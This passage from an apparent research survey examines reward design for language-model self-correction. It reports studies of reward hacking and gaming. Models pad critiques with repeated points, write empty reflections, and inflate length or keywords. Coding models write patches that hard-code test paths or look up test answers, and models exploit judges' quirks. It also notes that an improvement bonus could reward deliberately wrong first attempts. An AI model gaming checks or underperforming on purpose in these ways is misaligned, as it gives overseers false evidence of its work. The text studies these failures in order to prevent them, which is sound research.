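With only the penalty for giving up right answers, keeping a right answer would still be worth 1.5, but accepting a valid challenge would be worth only 1. The model would then do best to keep any first answer with more than a 40% chance of being right. A larger penalty would lower this threshold, and the model could avoid the penalty completely by never changing its answer. With only the penalty for refusing valid challenges, the model would do best to give up any first answer with less than a 60% chance of being right, and it could avoid the penalty by always accepting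 the challenge.

Abbasloo and Cheng trained several models that lost reward for giving up right answers but never for refusing valid challenges. Other parts of these models' training differed too, so the results don't isolate the effect of a one-sided penalty. In the closest comparison, with one training run each, a model with the one-sided penalty gave right final answers to 71.9% of questions and the model with both penalties to 72.2%. Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2025), whom they cite, tested one-sided training more directly and found that training a model only to resist persuasion, or only to accept it, makes it overcorrect.

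Abbasloo and Cheng also trained two models with a penalty of 2, instead of 0.5, for refusing valid challenges. By the same calculation, these models should hold only when they are at least two-thirds sure. They held 5.3 points less often when holding was correct and yielded 6.5 points more often when yielding was correct.

#### What paying for the verdict added

To separate the effect of giving a verdict from the effect of rewarding it, Abbasloo and Cheng trained a version that had to give a verdict but got no reward for a correct one. They gave every model the same first answers and challenges, written by 17 models for 327 questions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. "Holds" covers cases where only the first answer was right, and "yields" covers cases where only the challenge's answer was right.

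| Model | Holds | Yields | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.4% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
| Verdict required but unpaid | 83.2% | 65.9% | 74.6% |
| Verdict paid | 89.4% | 58.3% | 73.8% |
| Verdict paid, penalty of 2 for refusing | 84.1% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Rewarding a verdict on the answer raised holding by 6.2 points and lowered yielding by 7.6. Their mean showed no clear change, falling by 0.7 points (95% interval −1.5 to +0.1). The reward mainly made the model more inclined to hold, and raising the penalty for refusing valid challenges nearly undid this shift.

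Another measure, the odds of holding correctly multiplied by the odds of yielding correctly, is slightly higher with a reward for the verdict (11.8) than without one (9.6). The model may therefore have become a little better at telling good challenges from bad ones, but most of the improvement over the untrained model appeared without that reward.

Holding more and yielding less can still raise accuracy if bad challenges are more common than good ones. In this test, only the first answer was right in 39.9% of exchanges and only the challenge's answer was right in 16.4%, so the shift adds about 1.2 points to final accuracy. It would lower accuracy if most challenges were valid.

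Abbasloo and Cheng don't explain why the reward favoured holding. One possible reason is that about 60% of the challenges in training were wrong and the verdict reward was unbalanced, so "incorrect" was the better guess whenever the model couldn't tell. The model didn't always give that verdict, though. It accepted 41.8% of the challenges in training, where 39.5% were right, and 62.0% in a separate test, where 60.4% were right. In both cases its acceptance rate was close to the share of challenges that were right, but a model could match that share while accepting the wrong challenges.

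They also trained a version that judged its own answer without a challenge to consider. On nine benchmarks, its accuracy under challenge improved by about half as much as the full method's, or less. The comparison measured how models respond to challenges, which this version wasn't trained on, so it isn't a fair test of self-correction.

### Rewarding a critique by what happens next

Unlike a one-word verdict, a written critique can help a model fix its answer, but a program can't easily check whether the critique is good. One solution is to let a model revise its answer after reading the critique and reward the critique if the revision is right. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this approach to programming with a method called CTRL. One model criticises a program, another rewrites it, and the new program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment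 for testing code.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, showed what this reward misses by distinguishing helpful critiques, which lead to better revisions, from discriminating critiques, which correctly say whether the original answer was right. They train only the critic. A separate model, the actor, answers and revises without further training, so the critic can't increase its reward by making first answers worse.

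They first tested three rewards on grade-school problems with Qwen2.5-3B. One rewarded a correct revision, and another used the revision's score minus the first answer's score. Both made the critic too conservative. The actor changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones, but it hardly got better at fixing wrong answers. The derivation in the previous section implies that these two rewards should behave alike, because the first answer's score is already fixed when the critic writes.

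The third reward was 1 for a repair, 0.2 for keeping a right answer and 0 for a wrong revision. It made the critic too aggressive. The actor repaired more errors, but its rate of spoiling right answers did not fall as it should have. The critic loses only 0.2 when a right answer is spoiled. With the repair and loss rates used above, it would earn more reward on average by urging a change even when an answer was 92% likely to be right. Each of the three rewards improved the critic's judgement of either right or wrong answers and worsened its judgement of the other.

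Xi and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward only for a correct verdict. In the second, it gets 1 for a correct revision and 0.2 for a correct verdict, and a KL penalty keeps it close to the first-stage critic. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, where the actor got 36.9% of answers right without a critic.

| Training of the critic | Verdict accuracy | Accuracy after revision |
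|---|---|---|
| Retroformer, an earlier method that rewards only revisions | 65.1% | 44.5% |
| CTRL | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Critique-RL | 82.8% | 48.6% |
| Critique-RL without the first stage | 79.7% | 47.6% |
| Critique-RL without the verdict reward and KL penalty in the second stage | 77.7% | 47.3% |

Retroformer's verdicts were barely more accurate than labeling every answer "wrong", which would have scored 63.1% here. Critique-RL beat that score by almost 20 points. As with PAG, final accuracy improved much less than verdict accuracy.

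However, learning to judge answers apparently improved the critic's advice too. Critique-RL still gave the best results when Xi and colleagues used the answer check instead of the critic to decide which answers needed revising.

A single revision is a noisy measure of a critique, because a model can fail after good advice or succeed after bad advice. Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, sample several revisions instead. Their method, SCOP, trains one model to answer, criticise and correct. If $m$ of $n$ corrections after a critique are right, the critique earns

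$$\frac{m}{n} + h$$

where $h$ is −1 if hand-written rules detect a made-up claim in the critique and 0 otherwise. A right first answer earns 1, and a right final answer earns 1 plus a bonus.

A high success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the critique was useful. If the first answer is right, even an empty critique can score nearly 1 when the model keeps that answer. Comparing several critiques of the same answer is more informative, and the results of Bao and colleagues are consistent with this. With four critiques per answer and four corrections per critique, a model based on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 78.0% on four mathematics tests. Raising the number of corrections to 16 increased the average only to 78.3%, but raising the number of critiques to 16 increased it to 81.1%.

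On MATH, the model's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 76.6% after it criticised its answers. It changed 11.7% of all answers from wrong to right and 6.4% from right to wrong. Removing the critique reward lowered the average across the four tests by about five points. The model's first answers were the least accurate of the five methods compared, the best of which reached 73.9%. Bao and colleagues attribute this to their emphasis on revision over immediate answers. Deliberate mistakes on the first attempt are a less likely cause, since the reward gives an extra point for a right first answer and nothing for improvement between attempts.

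### Padded critiques

Designers can also reward the text of a critique directly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) does this for models that compare two responses, write critiques and choose the better response. These models don't correct their own answers, but they too can guess the right choice. When the choice was correct, the critique was still flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a judge with 7 billion parameters. Rewarding only the choice would reinforce those flawed critiques.

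Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for critiques that made the same points as a human critic. They first measured this by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. Making extra points can never lower recall, so the model learned to make too many. This raised its training reward but made it worse on benchmarks.

They then switched to the F1 score, which also accounts for how many of the model's points match the human's. This worked for a while, but after longer training the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became very long, and its critique reward rose while its reward for correct choices fell. Repeating a matching point probably raised the share of points that looked correct.

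To prevent this, they instructed the model that scores the critiques to check for repeated arguments first. They also rewarded a critique only when the final choice was correct. Removing the second rule lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 64.8% to 62.8%.

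## Paying for visible reflection and partial progress

Models rarely repair a wrong answer during training, so a reward for repairs gives them little to learn from. Many designers therefore add smaller rewards for things that tend to accompany a repair, such as passing more unit tests, writing phrases like "let me check", filling in a section marked for reflection, or reasoning at greater length. A model can earn these rewards far more often, but it can also earn them without repairing the answer.

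### The share of unit tests passed

A wrong program may still pass some of its tests. If the reward is 1 for passing all of them and 0 otherwise, a program that passes nine tests out of ten gets the same reward as one that crashes, and the model learns nothing from a group of eight failing programs. Rewarding the share of tests passed distinguishes programs that pass most of their tests from those that pass few or none.

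This reward also lets a model earn most of the reward without finishing a program. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, trained reasoning models with 8 billion parameters to revise programs over several turns. In preliminary studies with this reward, for which they give no figures, the models learned to keep producing partly correct programs. The researchers switched to staged scores: 1 for passing every test, 0.2 for passing at least half, 0 for passing some but fewer than half, and −0.1 for passing none.

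Suppose a program passes 90% of its tests, and the model can either submit it again or try a rewrite that will pass every test if it works and 30% if it doesn't. If the reward is the share of tests passed, resubmitting the old program earns 0.9, so the rewrite is worth trying only if it works more than 86% of the time. With the staged scores, the old program earns 0.2 and a failed rewrite earns 0, so the rewrite is worth trying if it works more than 20% of the time.

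Cho and colleagues got better results when they scored answers by the share of tests passed. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with CoCoS twice, once with each kind of score, and counted how many individual tests changed outcome between attempts.

| Test set | Score used in training | First attempt | Second attempt | Tests fixed | Tests broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | All or nothing | 45.0% | 51.2% | 10.5% | 3.4% |
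| MBPP | Share passed | 45.0% | 54.2% | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| HumanEval | All or nothing | 24.4% | 27.4% | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| HumanEval | Share passed | 29.3% | 32.3% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| ODEX | All or nothing | 23.0% | 25.7% | 9.8% | 3.9% |
| ODEX | Share passed | 23.0% | 28.9% | 34.2% | 0.0% |

A reward based on the share of tests passed falls when a program goes from passing two tests to passing one, while the all-or-nothing reward is 0 either way. This probably explains why the model trained on the share of tests passed broke fewer tests in all three sets. The evidence that it learned to correct itself better is weaker. The difference on MBPP is 15 problems out of 500, and on HumanEval both models gained 3.0 points between attempts. The ODEX figures need some caution, because Cho and colleagues write that around 40% of tests broke under the all-or-nothing reward, ten times the figure in their table.

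The two studies' findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues' staged scores still give some credit for partial success, whereas Cho and colleagues compared a score based on the share of tests passed with one that gives no partial credit. Cho and colleagues' model also solved very few of the MBPP problems before training, so an all-or-nothing score would often have been 0 for every attempt in a group. Chen and colleagues trained on stored exchanges in which a fine-tuned model had produced at least one correct program, so complete solutions were attainable.

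The number of tests matters too. MBPP problems typically have three, so the last one is worth a third of the reward. Chen and colleagues discarded problems with fewer than eight, so failing one test usually reduced the reward by much less. Their models also saw a failing test after each attempt, so they had a specific fault to fix, while Cho and colleagues' model had no feedback. Neither paper separates the effects of these differences.

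### Formats and keywords

COBALT also includes a format reward. A response in the wrong format loses 0.9, while one in the right format gains up to 0.1. Of that, up to 0.08 is for the length of the reasoning and up to 0.02 is for using words from a list that DeepSeek-R1's developers published.

Chen and colleagues cap the total reward at 1. A correct program in the right format already earns that much, so the bonus for length and keywords affects only failing programs. If every program in a group fails at the same stage, their rewards differ only by this bonus and a similarly small reward for passing more tests than before. GRPO rescales the scores, which can turn even these small differences into a full-sized update. In such a group, longer reasoning earns more reward whether or not it brings the program closer to working, though it may eventually help the model find a solution.

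In *SRPO*, Wan, Dou and colleagues (2025) reward vision-language models for writing a solution, a reflection between two tags, and a second solution. They earn 0.25 for using the tags and another 0.25 for keeping a right answer in the second solution. A model that leaves the reflection empty and repeats a right answer therefore earns an extra 0.5, as much as it gets for the right answer itself.

A further reward of up to 0.1 depends on length and is highest when the whole response is twice as long as the first solution. A model can reach this length by writing a brief, superficial reflection and copying its first solution. If a careful check makes the response two and a half times as long as the first solution, the length reward falls to about 0.01.

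The reward for tags has little effect once the model has learned the format. When every response in a group includes the tags, each receives the same 0.25, which cancels out when the group's average reward is subtracted. The reward then neither encourages empty reflections nor improves reflections.

Wan and colleagues' paper describes a safer outcome reward than the version Ding and colleagues tested. The paper gives 0.5 for a right first solution, for a total of 0.75 for two right answers and 0.5 for a repair. Ding and colleagues' values match a version that gives the 0.5 for a right second solution instead, so a repair earns more than two right answers.

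Wan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.5 on five benchmarks, compared with 49.8 for ordinary GRPO. Without the reward for the reflection's effect on the answer, the average was 52.0, and without the length reward it was 53.1. The average fell to 51.2 without the initial fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples with reflections by a larger model. These are final accuracies, so some or all of the gain could come from better first solutions. The main text includes examples of corrected answers but not a count of them.

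*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names two ways models exploit such rewards. "Reward-form hacking" is settling on a high-scoring template whatever the input. "Evidence hacking" is mentioning objects in an image to collect a bonus for citing evidence, without basing the answer on them.

### How often written reflection changes an answer

Researchers sometimes treat reflective phrases as evidence that a model corrects itself. In *Reflective Recovery* (2026), which introduces a method for learning from mistakes, a trained model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times and "reconsider" 66 times on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while a baseline wrote them 60 and 29 times. These counts don't show how often the phrases led to a better answer.

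A model may also write such phrases more often because it makes more mistakes. In *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026), a model that had learned to describe the physical system before calculating used fewer of them than the original model. Both models correctly answered 4.43 m/s on a problem about two buckets hanging from a pulley, but only the original model got a sign wrong along the way and had to correct it. A reward for keywords would have favoured the original model's response.

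Reflective language can still indicate whether a model's reasoning is correct. *ReasoningFlow* sorted the comments that three reasoning models made on their own steps. Steps were correct 78.1% of the time when the comment was favourable, 66.2% when it expressed uncertainty, and 45.6% when it was negative. But these models weren't rewarded for any particular phrase. Rewarding expressions of doubt would encourage a model to doubt correct steps too, making its comments less informative.

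Even an informative comment may not change the answer. Kang and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely changed an answer after reaching one. They collected 3,427 responses from each model and used another model to find the possible answers in them. Human checkers agreed with 94% of the answers it marked in a sample. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, even though they had more errors to find on the hard ones. Stopping the reflection early saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by at most 2.9%.

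This method misses errors that a model fixes before giving its first answer, and some of the useful doubt in *ReasoningFlow* may occur at that stage. But it measures what a reward for self-correction is supposed to increase. Ding and colleagues' "Wait" test showed that inserting the phrase alone has little effect.

Reflection can also do harm. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested prompts for self-reflection on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. On questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most or all of a model's candidate answers were wrong, but often hurt when at least half were right. Rewarding reflection on every question would encourage it even where it tends to hurt.

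A better measure would look at what the reflection does. The judge in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) counts a response as reflective only if it checks, reconsiders or corrects some reasoning. Stating confidence or doubt doesn't count. *FoE* (2026) goes further. It uses a stronger model to find the shortest series of steps that would correct an error, then counts how many the reflection completes in order. Both measures depend on another model's judgement, so using them as rewards would give the model being trained something new to exploit.

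### Length

Designers reward length because training on correct answers alone can shorten a model's reasoning. In *MetaAct-RL*, Xi, Wang and colleagues (2026) first taught small models to mix ordinary reasoning steps with steps that criticize or refine earlier ones. Reinforcement learning on final answers then reduced refinement from 2.7% of steps to 1.2%, and criticism from 31.9% to 25.4%.

One experiment added a reward bonus proportional to the response's length divided by the average length of 16 responses to the same problem from the model before reinforcement learning. The model began to write meaningless or made-up text. Its response length and reward rose quickly while its accuracy fell.

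A model can lengthen a response just by repeating itself. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an example in which a model found the correct answer, 49, and then confirmed it repeatedly. Wang and colleagues' judging model similarly repeated its critiques.

### Rewarding behaviour only when the answer is correct

A correctness gate can prevent this by giving the extra reward only if the answer is right. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) proposed one after an ungated reward failed in a search agent, a model that looks up information to answer questions.

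The agent's reward was the sum of five terms. Two rewarded it for sharing words with the reference answer (an F1 score from 0 to 1) and for using words from the retrieved text. The other three penalized it for making many searches, repeating searches and writing malformed requests. At step 500, the agent's answers to held-out questions matched the reference exactly 26.8% of the time. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and the agent looked well behaved, scoring about 88% for using retrieved text and making only about one search per question, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. After Verma doubled the maximum response length, training collapsed again at step 1,416.

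The agent had earned the behaviour points whether or not its answer was right. Verma's new reward was

$$F + F\,\sigma(F)\,B, \qquad \sigma(F) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}$$

where $F$ is the answer's F1 score and $B$ is the total of the four behaviour terms. The multiplier on $B$ is 0 when $F$ is 0, 0.31 when $F$ is 0.5 and 0.73 when $F$ is 1. It rises smoothly, so an answer that is partly right still earns some behaviour points.

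Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking. In a later comparison, a version without the gate did worse but didn't collapse, so the gate may not have been the only change that helped. A version without any behaviour terms collapsed at around step 600. The behaviour terms were therefore useful, even though the agent had exploited them in their original form.

However, the gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers. When $F$ is 0, an agent can make 20 pointless searches at no cost.

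Verma points out a larger problem. The gate gives almost no behaviour reward when nearly every answer is wrong. Designers often add these rewards because correct answers or repairs are rare, so the gate removes them where the model most needs another signal. COBALT's cap does the opposite, keeping the bonus for failing programs and removing it for correct ones.

#### A gated reward for length

MetaAct-RL shows that restricting a bonus to right answers doesn't always stop reward hacking. After the first length bonus failed, Xi and colleagues gave it only for right answers and penalized wrong answers in proportion to their length. They also limited the length ratio in both the bonus and the penalty to between 0.5 and 1.5. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B.

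| Reward | MATH | GSM8K | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length terms | 23.38% | 51.78% | 332.7 |
| Gated, ratio limited to 0.5–1.5 | 25.00% | 52.92% | 513.3 |
| Gated, no upper limit | 8.46% | 31.46% | 1,024.0 |

Without the upper limit, responses grew to the maximum of 1,024 tokens and accuracy collapsed. The incentive is easy to calculate. With $\rho$ for the length ratio and $a$ for the chance of a right answer, a right answer earned $1+\rho$ and a wrong one lost $0.5\rho$. The average reward was therefore

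$$a(1+\rho) - 0.5(1-a)\rho = a + \rho\,(1.5a - 0.5)$$

Writing more increases the average reward whenever the model is right more than a third of the time. Longer responses can also make up for lower accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time at the usual length earns an average reward of 1.0, while one that is right 50% of the time at three times the length earns 1.25. Once responses reached the token limit, many probably ended before giving an answer, which would explain why accuracy fell so far.

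#### Empty reflection on right answers

The gate also rewards empty reflections as much as useful ones when the final answer is right. Suppose a right final answer earns 1, plus 0.3 if the response contains a reflection. A model that finds and fixes an error earns 1.3, and so does one that was right at first and adds "let me check, yes, that is correct". Actually checking a right answer earns no more than adding that sentence, and might lead the model to replace the answer with a wrong one.

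If reflections are rewarded only when the second attempt is right, most of the rewards could go to reflections that had no error to fix. This would happen if right second attempts mostly follow right first ones, as they did for the untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash. A designer could instead reward a reflection only when a wrong answer becomes right. But that is an improvement bonus, and if it also reinforces the first attempt, it gives the model an incentive to get that attempt wrong on purpose.

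### Starting from a mistake

Designers can also make corrections more common instead of rewarding signs of them. In half of their training runs, Xi and colleagues had the model continue from just after an incorrect step in a solution that eventually reached the right answer. This gave the model an error to fix, so the ordinary reward for a correct answer could reinforce the correction.

Without these restarts, accuracy on MATH fell from 25.00% to 23.31%. Restarting from ordinary reasoning steps instead gave 23.03%, so the benefit seems to come from practising on errors, although the differences are small. With both the restarts and the limited length reward, refinements rose to 8.8% of steps. Xi and colleagues kept adding correct solutions that the model found during training, which should help keep the errors similar to its current ones. They started the other half of the runs from the beginning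 of the problem, so the model also practised on solutions that might contain no error.

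## Errors in the check itself: answer keys, unit tests and model judges

Real answer checks accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, which the calculations so far have ignored. Rewards for correction are especially sensitive to these errors because they depend on how the score changes between attempts, so one mistaken score can make a useless change look like a repair.

### Counting repairs with a faulty check

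Let $f$ be the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the check accepts, and $g$ the false rejection rate, which is the share of right answers that it rejects. Suppose a model replaces one wrong answer with another. The check records a repair if it rejects the first answer and accepts the second. If its errors on the two answers are independent, the probability of this is

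$$(1-f)\,f$$

When a model rewords a right answer without changing its meaning, the check records a repair with probability $g(1-g)$. Both probabilities are 9% if $f$ and $g$ are 10%. The table applies these error rates to the harder set of 100 problems from the first section, assuming the model writes every second attempt from scratch.

| What really happened | Problems | Recorded as repairs |
|---|---|---|
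| Wrong–right | 10 | 8.1 |
| Wrong–wrong | 30 | 2.7 |
| Right–right | 54 | 4.9 |
| Right–wrong | 6 | 0.1 |
| Total | 100 | 15.7 |

Only about half of the recorded repairs are real. Almost two-thirds of the false ones are reworded right answers, because so many of the model's first answers were right. Copying an answer produces no false repairs if the check is a fixed program, because the same text always gets the same score.

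The check also records false losses. It counts 12.5 right-to-wrong changes instead of six, so the net change comes out at 3.2 points instead of 4. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the general rule. If $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average score is

$$(1-f-g)\,R + f$$

With both error rates at 10%, right answers earn an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, so the difference shrinks to 80% of its true size. Rewards of the form $r_2 - k\,r_1$ therefore still favour the same behaviour on average. Randomly rewriting a wrong answer gains reward as often as it loses it.

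This balance disappears if the model gets a second attempt only after the check has rejected the first, as in Liu and colleagues' "try again" training and Bensal and colleagues' reflection method. The probability that a wrong answer passes within two attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^2 = 2f - f^2$$

which is 19% when $f$ is 10%. Within ten attempts it is 65%. Changing the answer is then worthwhile even if the model has no idea what was wrong with it, and in Bensal and colleagues' method the reflection before the lucky attempt gets the credit. False rejections mislead the model in another way. It learns that its right answer failed, writes a reflection on an error that doesn't exist, and can earn the reward by giving the same answer in a different form.

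Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that more retries don't make the accepted answers more reliable. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, and both error rates are still 10%. If it retries until an answer passes, that answer is right 69% of the time, however many attempts it is allowed. If it solves the problem in 60% of its attempts, the figure is 93%. They conclude that no number of retries can bring a weak model up to the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one.

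### Random errors and repeated ones

If a check's errors are random, they mostly slow training down. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled how the share $p$ of wrong answers to a problem changes under GRPO:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{1-f-g}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the spread of the scores. If the check accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, $1-f-g$ is positive and the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. If it accepts wrong answers more often, wrong answers come to dominate. When Rad and colleagues added random errors to the scores while training on Python problems, accuracy rose or fell in line with the formula.

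The delay can still be long. With a perfect check, doubling the training time eventually cuts the share of wrong answers to a quarter, but with false rejections, doubling only halves that share. Cai and colleagues correct for the errors by changing the reward to $(r-f)/(1-f-g)$, which in the example gives 1.125 for an accepted answer and −0.125 for a rejected one. The corrected reward equals the true reward on average. The correction has to come after GRPO's rescaling, which would otherwise cancel it.

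Real checks, however, tend to repeat the same mistakes, and a model can learn what they are. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added specific errors to an otherwise perfect check. When the check rejected right answers in a common format, the models learned to avoid the format and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect check. Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the check accepted any answer close enough to the right one, by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, and their accuracy stopped rising well below the level they reached with a perfect check.

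The damage also depended on what the models learned along with the mistake. When the check accepted any response containing "Certainly", the models added the word to mostly sound arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", they wrote imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The initial overall error rate did not predict these outcomes.

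Egashira and colleagues trained on single attempts, but the near-miss result also matters for self-correction. Although a second look might catch a small arithmetic slip, an answer with that slip already earns full reward under such a check, so the model gains nothing by fixing it.

### Answer keys

Comparing a final answer with a reference is the strictest check in common use, and it typically errs by rejecting correct answers. A simple program may reject 12/36 when the key lists 1/3. Cai and colleagues cite a mathematics dataset in which over 38% of the answers a rule-based checker marked wrong were right. This is a share of the rejected answers, so it isn't the same as $g$. A model that simplifies the fraction at its second attempt would earn the reward for a repair, like the models in the first section that gained accuracy by making their answers readable.

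A model can also match the answer key without using the intended reasoning. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this "solution hacking" in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. The model searches for the answer, guesses it or tries out candidates instead of doing the derivation the question was meant to test. Across the frontier models in the study, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers credited as correct involved solution hacking. It was more common on harder problems, rising from 2.2% of solutions on ordinary problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. The automatic judge used to produce these figures caught only 61% of the cases that experts had identified, so the true rates may be higher.

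Some of the cases are debatable. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers around 200,162 for primality and multiplied sequences of primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as hacking because it avoids number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves that the answer is right.

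The study tested finished models, so any link to training is a conjecture. An answer key gives the same reward whether a model derives an answer or finds it by search, so it might strengthen search wherever search is easier. A second attempt could strengthen it further, because a model can propose a candidate first and test it against the problem's conditions afterwards. This is a sensible way to correct an answer when only one candidate can fit the conditions, but when several can, the model is guessing which one the key accepts.

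### Unit tests

Unit tests check a program only on the cases someone thought to include. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how this affects training. An extended version of MBPP adds about 105 tests per problem to the usual three. Zhang trained the same small model on the same 250 problems with either the original tests or only the additional ones, running each setup five times for 400 steps.

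The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the additional tests, 47.6% were wrong, and the rest failed because of faults in the test suites. Yet on new problems the model trained with the weak tests was only 0.20 points behind. The rate of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model already made rather than teaching it to exploit the tests, and limits this conclusion to small models and short runs.

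Stronger models can find many more ways to exploit weak tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models tried to write patches that passed the tests of real software projects without solving the reported problem. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix for 22.4% of 49 tasks. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%. The false acceptance rate therefore depends on the model as well as the tests, and it can rise as training makes the model more capable.

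These models had instructions to cheat, but similar patches turn up in ordinary training data. Rajan checked 873 solutions from a coding agent's fine-tuning data, all of which had passed their tests. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case mentioned in the problem description. Most of these differences were harmless, but a reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 solutions to be wrong. One contained a special case for the exact path that the test used. Another checked for the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a table. A model that sees a failing test between attempts, as in COBALT, could make its program pass in the same way.

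### Step labels

Some designers reward each step of a solution as well as the final answer. To do this, they train a process reward model to judge steps, using a large number of steps labelled right or wrong. Human labels are expensive, so developers often label a step by having a model continue from it several times and checking whether it reaches the right answer.

Self-correction undermines this method, as Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. In the version they studied, a step counts as right if at least one of eight continuations ends in the right answer. But a continuation can get there by repairing the step. If the model repairs a particular wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that the step gets a "right" label is

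$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%$$

If it repairs the step 25% of the time, the chance is 90%. The labels become less reliable as a model gets better at correcting itself. A reward built on them would give the model credit for any mistake it can recover from, so training would not discourage those mistakes.

Xie and colleagues used another model to check the successful continuations. If a later step explicitly corrected the step being labelled, the continuation no longer counted as evidence that the step was correct. This raised the F1 score, measured against human labels, by 3.3 to 16.4 points, depending on which model wrote the continuations. They then trained a process reward model on the filtered labels and used it to revise the labels that differed strongly from its own predictions.

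The benefit was smaller when each process reward model was used to pick the best of eight solutions to mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 71.5% with the original labels, 74.7% with the filtered ones and 75.9% with the full method, but a majority vote over the eight solutions reached 75.8%. These experiments used the models to rank finished solutions, so they don't show how the labels would perform as a training reward.

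### Rubrics

For open-ended questions, designers often write a rubric for each question, which is a list of weighted criteria. A judging model decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with such rewards on medical and scientific questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and relatively weak model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three frontier models then graded the same responses against the same rubrics.

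At regular points in training, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three frontier models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. A typical mistake was to credit a criterion when the response met only one of its two requirements.

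The weak judge had looked far more reliable on the untrained model's medical responses, where it wrongly credited only 10.3% of the criteria. As in the example of the 100 problems, errors make up a much larger share of score changes than of the scores themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues compared successive versions of a model, but an improvement bonus based on rubric scores would reward the same kind of change between two attempts.

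*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in a rubric before training begins, and describes another method that drops some criteria at random at every step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study judges' mistakes under controlled conditions by planting known biases in a judge and observing when a model begins to exploit them.

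### Learned reward models

A reward model scores responses without written criteria. It learns to do this from pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used such models to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to reply to counselling patients and to write stories.

In both tasks, the reward kept rising while scores on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. The counselling model's benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. About 60% of its replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. In the other task, nearly every story contained "galactic", whatever the prompt. A model revising its own work could presumably raise its score by adding such features without fixing the faults.

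An obvious remedy is to train the reward model to penalise these habits. Baldo and colleagues made about 15,000 new pairs in which the preferred reply showed none of the known habits and the other showed at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed (78.6% against 78.5%). When they trained the counselling model against it, benchmark scores again rose and then fell, but the model picked up mostly different habits.

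Correcting the reward during training worked better. Every five steps, a language model looks through recent responses for habits that the reward model seems to favour and writes a penalty for each new one. A response loses 0.5 for every penalised habit it shows. With this method, the counselling model ended at 3.80. The method can only react to habits that have already appeared, and it adds another model judge, which can make errors of its own.

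### The model as its own judge

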